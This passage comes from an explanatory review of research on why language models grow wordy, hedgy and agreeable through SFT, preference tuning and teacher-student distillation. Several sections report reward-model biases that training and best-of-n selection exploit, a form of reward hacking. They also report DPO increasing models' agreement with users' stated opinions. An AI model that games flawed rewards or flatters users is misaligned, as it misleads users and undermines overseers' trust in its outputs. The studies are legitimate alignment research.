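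### How preference tuning could add length

None of these three studies can show where the wordiness came from. Two assistants could add the same 300 characters to their answers to "Who wrote 1984?" even if one learned to do so from its teacher model and the other from a reward model that scored fuller answers higher. Hakim suggests preference tuning as a plausible origin but doesn't test it, and Borisov and colleagues can only attribute the differences to post-training in general.

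The case for preference tuning begins with how strongly it can amplify a small preference. SFT only teaches a student to match the mix of answers in its data. Preference tuning instead seeks high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The best solution to that problem is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its SFT version. A reward model normally treats the probability that a judge prefers one answer as the logistic function of the difference in reward. If judges choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the longer one has a reward advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

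With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, this advantage multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. In the earlier example of a teacher with 200- and 300-word answers, choosing the favourites raised the average only to 260 words. If a model starts with an even mix of the two, full preference tuning would make it write the longer answer 98% of the time, for an average of 298 words. Even a slight bias in the reward therefore matters, although developers stop training well before this point and many take steps to control length.

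### How far reward models depart from people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such biases directly. They studied five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones. Because these features occur together in ordinary answers and may also accompany better content, they had a model rewrite an answer to strengthen only one feature at a time. They then had it rewrite the result to remove that feature, and compared the two rewrites. Since the model had written both, a preference for its rewriting style couldn't explain the choice between them.

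They made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority verdict of three people on each pair. They compared these verdicts with the choices of three LLM judges and four reward models, all four trained on the same large preference dataset. On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The reward models also preferred lists, but so did people, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

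The figures probably overstate the problem, because people could call a pair a tie and the formula counts a tie as a vote against the altered answer. If a reward model slightly preferred the longer of two answers that people considered equal, the formula counted a disagreement. Still, ties alone are unlikely to explain the large differences for vagueness.

To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models seem to have learned strong preferences from weak patterns in the data.

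Very little data may be enough to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave one a significant bias towards particular formats by adding biased examples that made up less than 1% of its training data. They found that later training easily exploited the bias, because a model can add a list more easily than it can improve an answer. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward also exploited the bias, without further training.

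Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and retrained the models to keep rejecting that answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no real change on a general test of reward models. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by about four points for lists and for agreement with the user. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the repaired models, so we don't know how much its answers would change.

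### Newer reward models and expressions of doubt

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong solution, a correct one of about 170 words, and a padded correct one of about 480 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should choose either correct solution over the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured the padded solutions, while several leading models from the past two years were more likely to reject a correct solution if it was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

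All five reward models penalized hedges. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. Every model preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same wrong answer with it. When a correct answer had the phrase, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Preference tuning is therefore a doubtful explanation for admissions of uncertainty. A model tuned with these rewards would learn to avoid "I'm not sure", even when its answer is wrong. But if its reward model resembled those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, it would also learn to make broad, safe statements. It would then rarely admit doubt on factual questions but still fill its essays with remarks about how complex the subject is. That fits the habits measured in released models fairly well, though nobody has shown that these rewards caused them.

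### Whether people reward length

If people prefer long answers, correcting reward models to agree with people won't remove the padding. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) has the most data on whether they do. Nearly 24,000 people in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about a topic they cared about and chose the better one. The results cover 51 models and about 50,000 decisive votes.

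For each standard deviation of extra length, an answer's odds of winning fell by about 4%, after adjusting for how good each model is overall. The same increase in how well the answer achieved the user's goal raised the odds by 28%, and the same increase in flattery raised them by 12%. Prolific also found that the more effective model won without the help of length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as a less effective but wordier or more flattering model won.

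The shares that Prolific gives imply that this ratio covers only about a quarter of the contests and has narrowed to roughly 1.7 to 1 in 2026. An LLM scored effectiveness and flattery, so the comparison of "substance" with "surface" depends partly on a model's judgment. Prolific also sells access to human participants, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that people judge well. It supplied most of the raters for Bharadwaj and colleagues.

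The length result is harder to dismiss, because word counts don't depend on judgment. It conflicts with the seven-language comparison of LLM judges, in which annotators chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time. This may be because those annotators compared finished answers, while Prolific's participants had to read each reply before continuing their own conversation. Some participants complained of "walls of text" but still chose the wordier model for its content. People probably reward information more than length, but a reward model trained on their choices can easily fail to distinguish the two.

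### Measurements after each stage

A more direct test is to ask one model the same questions before SFT, after SFT and after preference tuning. Most published comparisons are less complete. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base models with their finished versions, and the finished versions gave longer explanations for their answers in every case and on every benchmark. This shows that training after pretraining adds length, but not which stage adds it.

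Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, made a similar comparison of 24 style features, including headings, lists and stock phrases. It found no statistically significant change across four pairs of models and concluded that alignment doesn't make models' style more extreme. But the average overuse of these features, compared with human text, rose by 1,194%, 174% and 138% in three pairs and fell by 14% in the other. Changes this large and variable suggest that the test was too weak to detect an effect. Headings alone account for more than four fifths of the tuned model's average in the first pair.

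*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on style, following Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through each training stage. The conventions that distinguish one model's answers from another's appeared during SFT. Preference tuning then strengthened some of these differences and weakened others. This supports the view that many habits originate in SFT and that preference tuning selects among them.

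In a separate comparison of 18 finished models, Qiu and colleagues found that answer length depends strongly on the model. Two answers to the same open-ended prompt differed by an average of 486 characters when they came from the same model and 1,511 when they came from different models. These figures measure differences in length, not whether any answer is too long.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests four open training recipes for a related habit, agreeing with the user. In all four, later training made models agree more with an opinion the user had stated. In Olmo 3.1 32B, agreement rose most sharply during DPO, which followed SFT, going from 19 to 42, apparently in percentage points. Preference tuning can therefore strengthen a habit that users may like, but the result doesn't necessarily apply to length.

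SFT can also make a model much less wordy. *TUDUM* (2026) describes tuning Qwen3.5-27B, an existing reasoning model, to reason in Turkish:

| Test | Average words before SFT | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 7,163 | 4,202 |
| Turkish MMLU | 1,266 | 404 |
| IFEval | 1,752 | 330 |

Its developers think the model probably copied the shorter reasoning in the teacher's data. Turkish also packs more into each word than English, so part of the drop in length may come from the change of language. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 81.7 to 75.8, so this is a poor way to make a model concise, but it is good evidence that SFT can shorten responses as well as lengthen them.

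Developers already try to control answer length during preference tuning. For the Instruct version of *Olmo 3*, Ai2 made several DPO datasets with different limits on answer length, took the best model from each, and weighed performance against length before choosing one. When candidates tied after reinforcement learning, Ai2 gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help.

No published study seems to have counted hedges after each stage of one model's training. Even figures for response length on ordinary questions are hard to find for every stage. Ai2 publishes the intermediate versions of its models, so running YapBench on them would be an easy way to start.

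### When a tuned model becomes the teacher

Such measurements would not fully answer the question, because SFT data often comes from models that have already had preference tuning. Tülu 3's SFT data includes answers from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o learned to write summaries because its reward model scored them highly, and Tülu 3 copied the summaries, they would appear after SFT in a stage-by-stage test of Tülu 3. The test would correctly show when Tülu 3 learned the habit, but not that the habit began in GPT-4o's preference tuning.

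The effects can then accumulate. If each student matches its teacher's length exactly, preference tuning adds 10%, and the result becomes the next teacher, answers are 61% longer after five rounds. Reward models could also strengthen the cycle. Fein and colleagues found that they give higher or lower scores to text that resembles particular models' writing, so a student that copies a teacher whose style scores well starts preference tuning with an advantage.

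Hedges can lose their meaning in the same cycle. Suppose a teacher model learns from its reward model to add general qualifications to its essays. A student model trained on those essays copies the qualifications but lacks the teacher's knowledge, so they are even less related to what the student is unsure about. If the reward model also penalises "I'm not sure", preference tuning removes the one kind of hedge that might have been useful.

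The cycle doesn't have to lengthen answers. Released models show no clear trend towards more padding, and several recent judges and reward models penalise it. Prolific reports that Anthropic's Claude models dropped much of their padding within one generation. If a developer limits a model's answer length in preference tuning, later models trained on that model's answers should also start out more concise.
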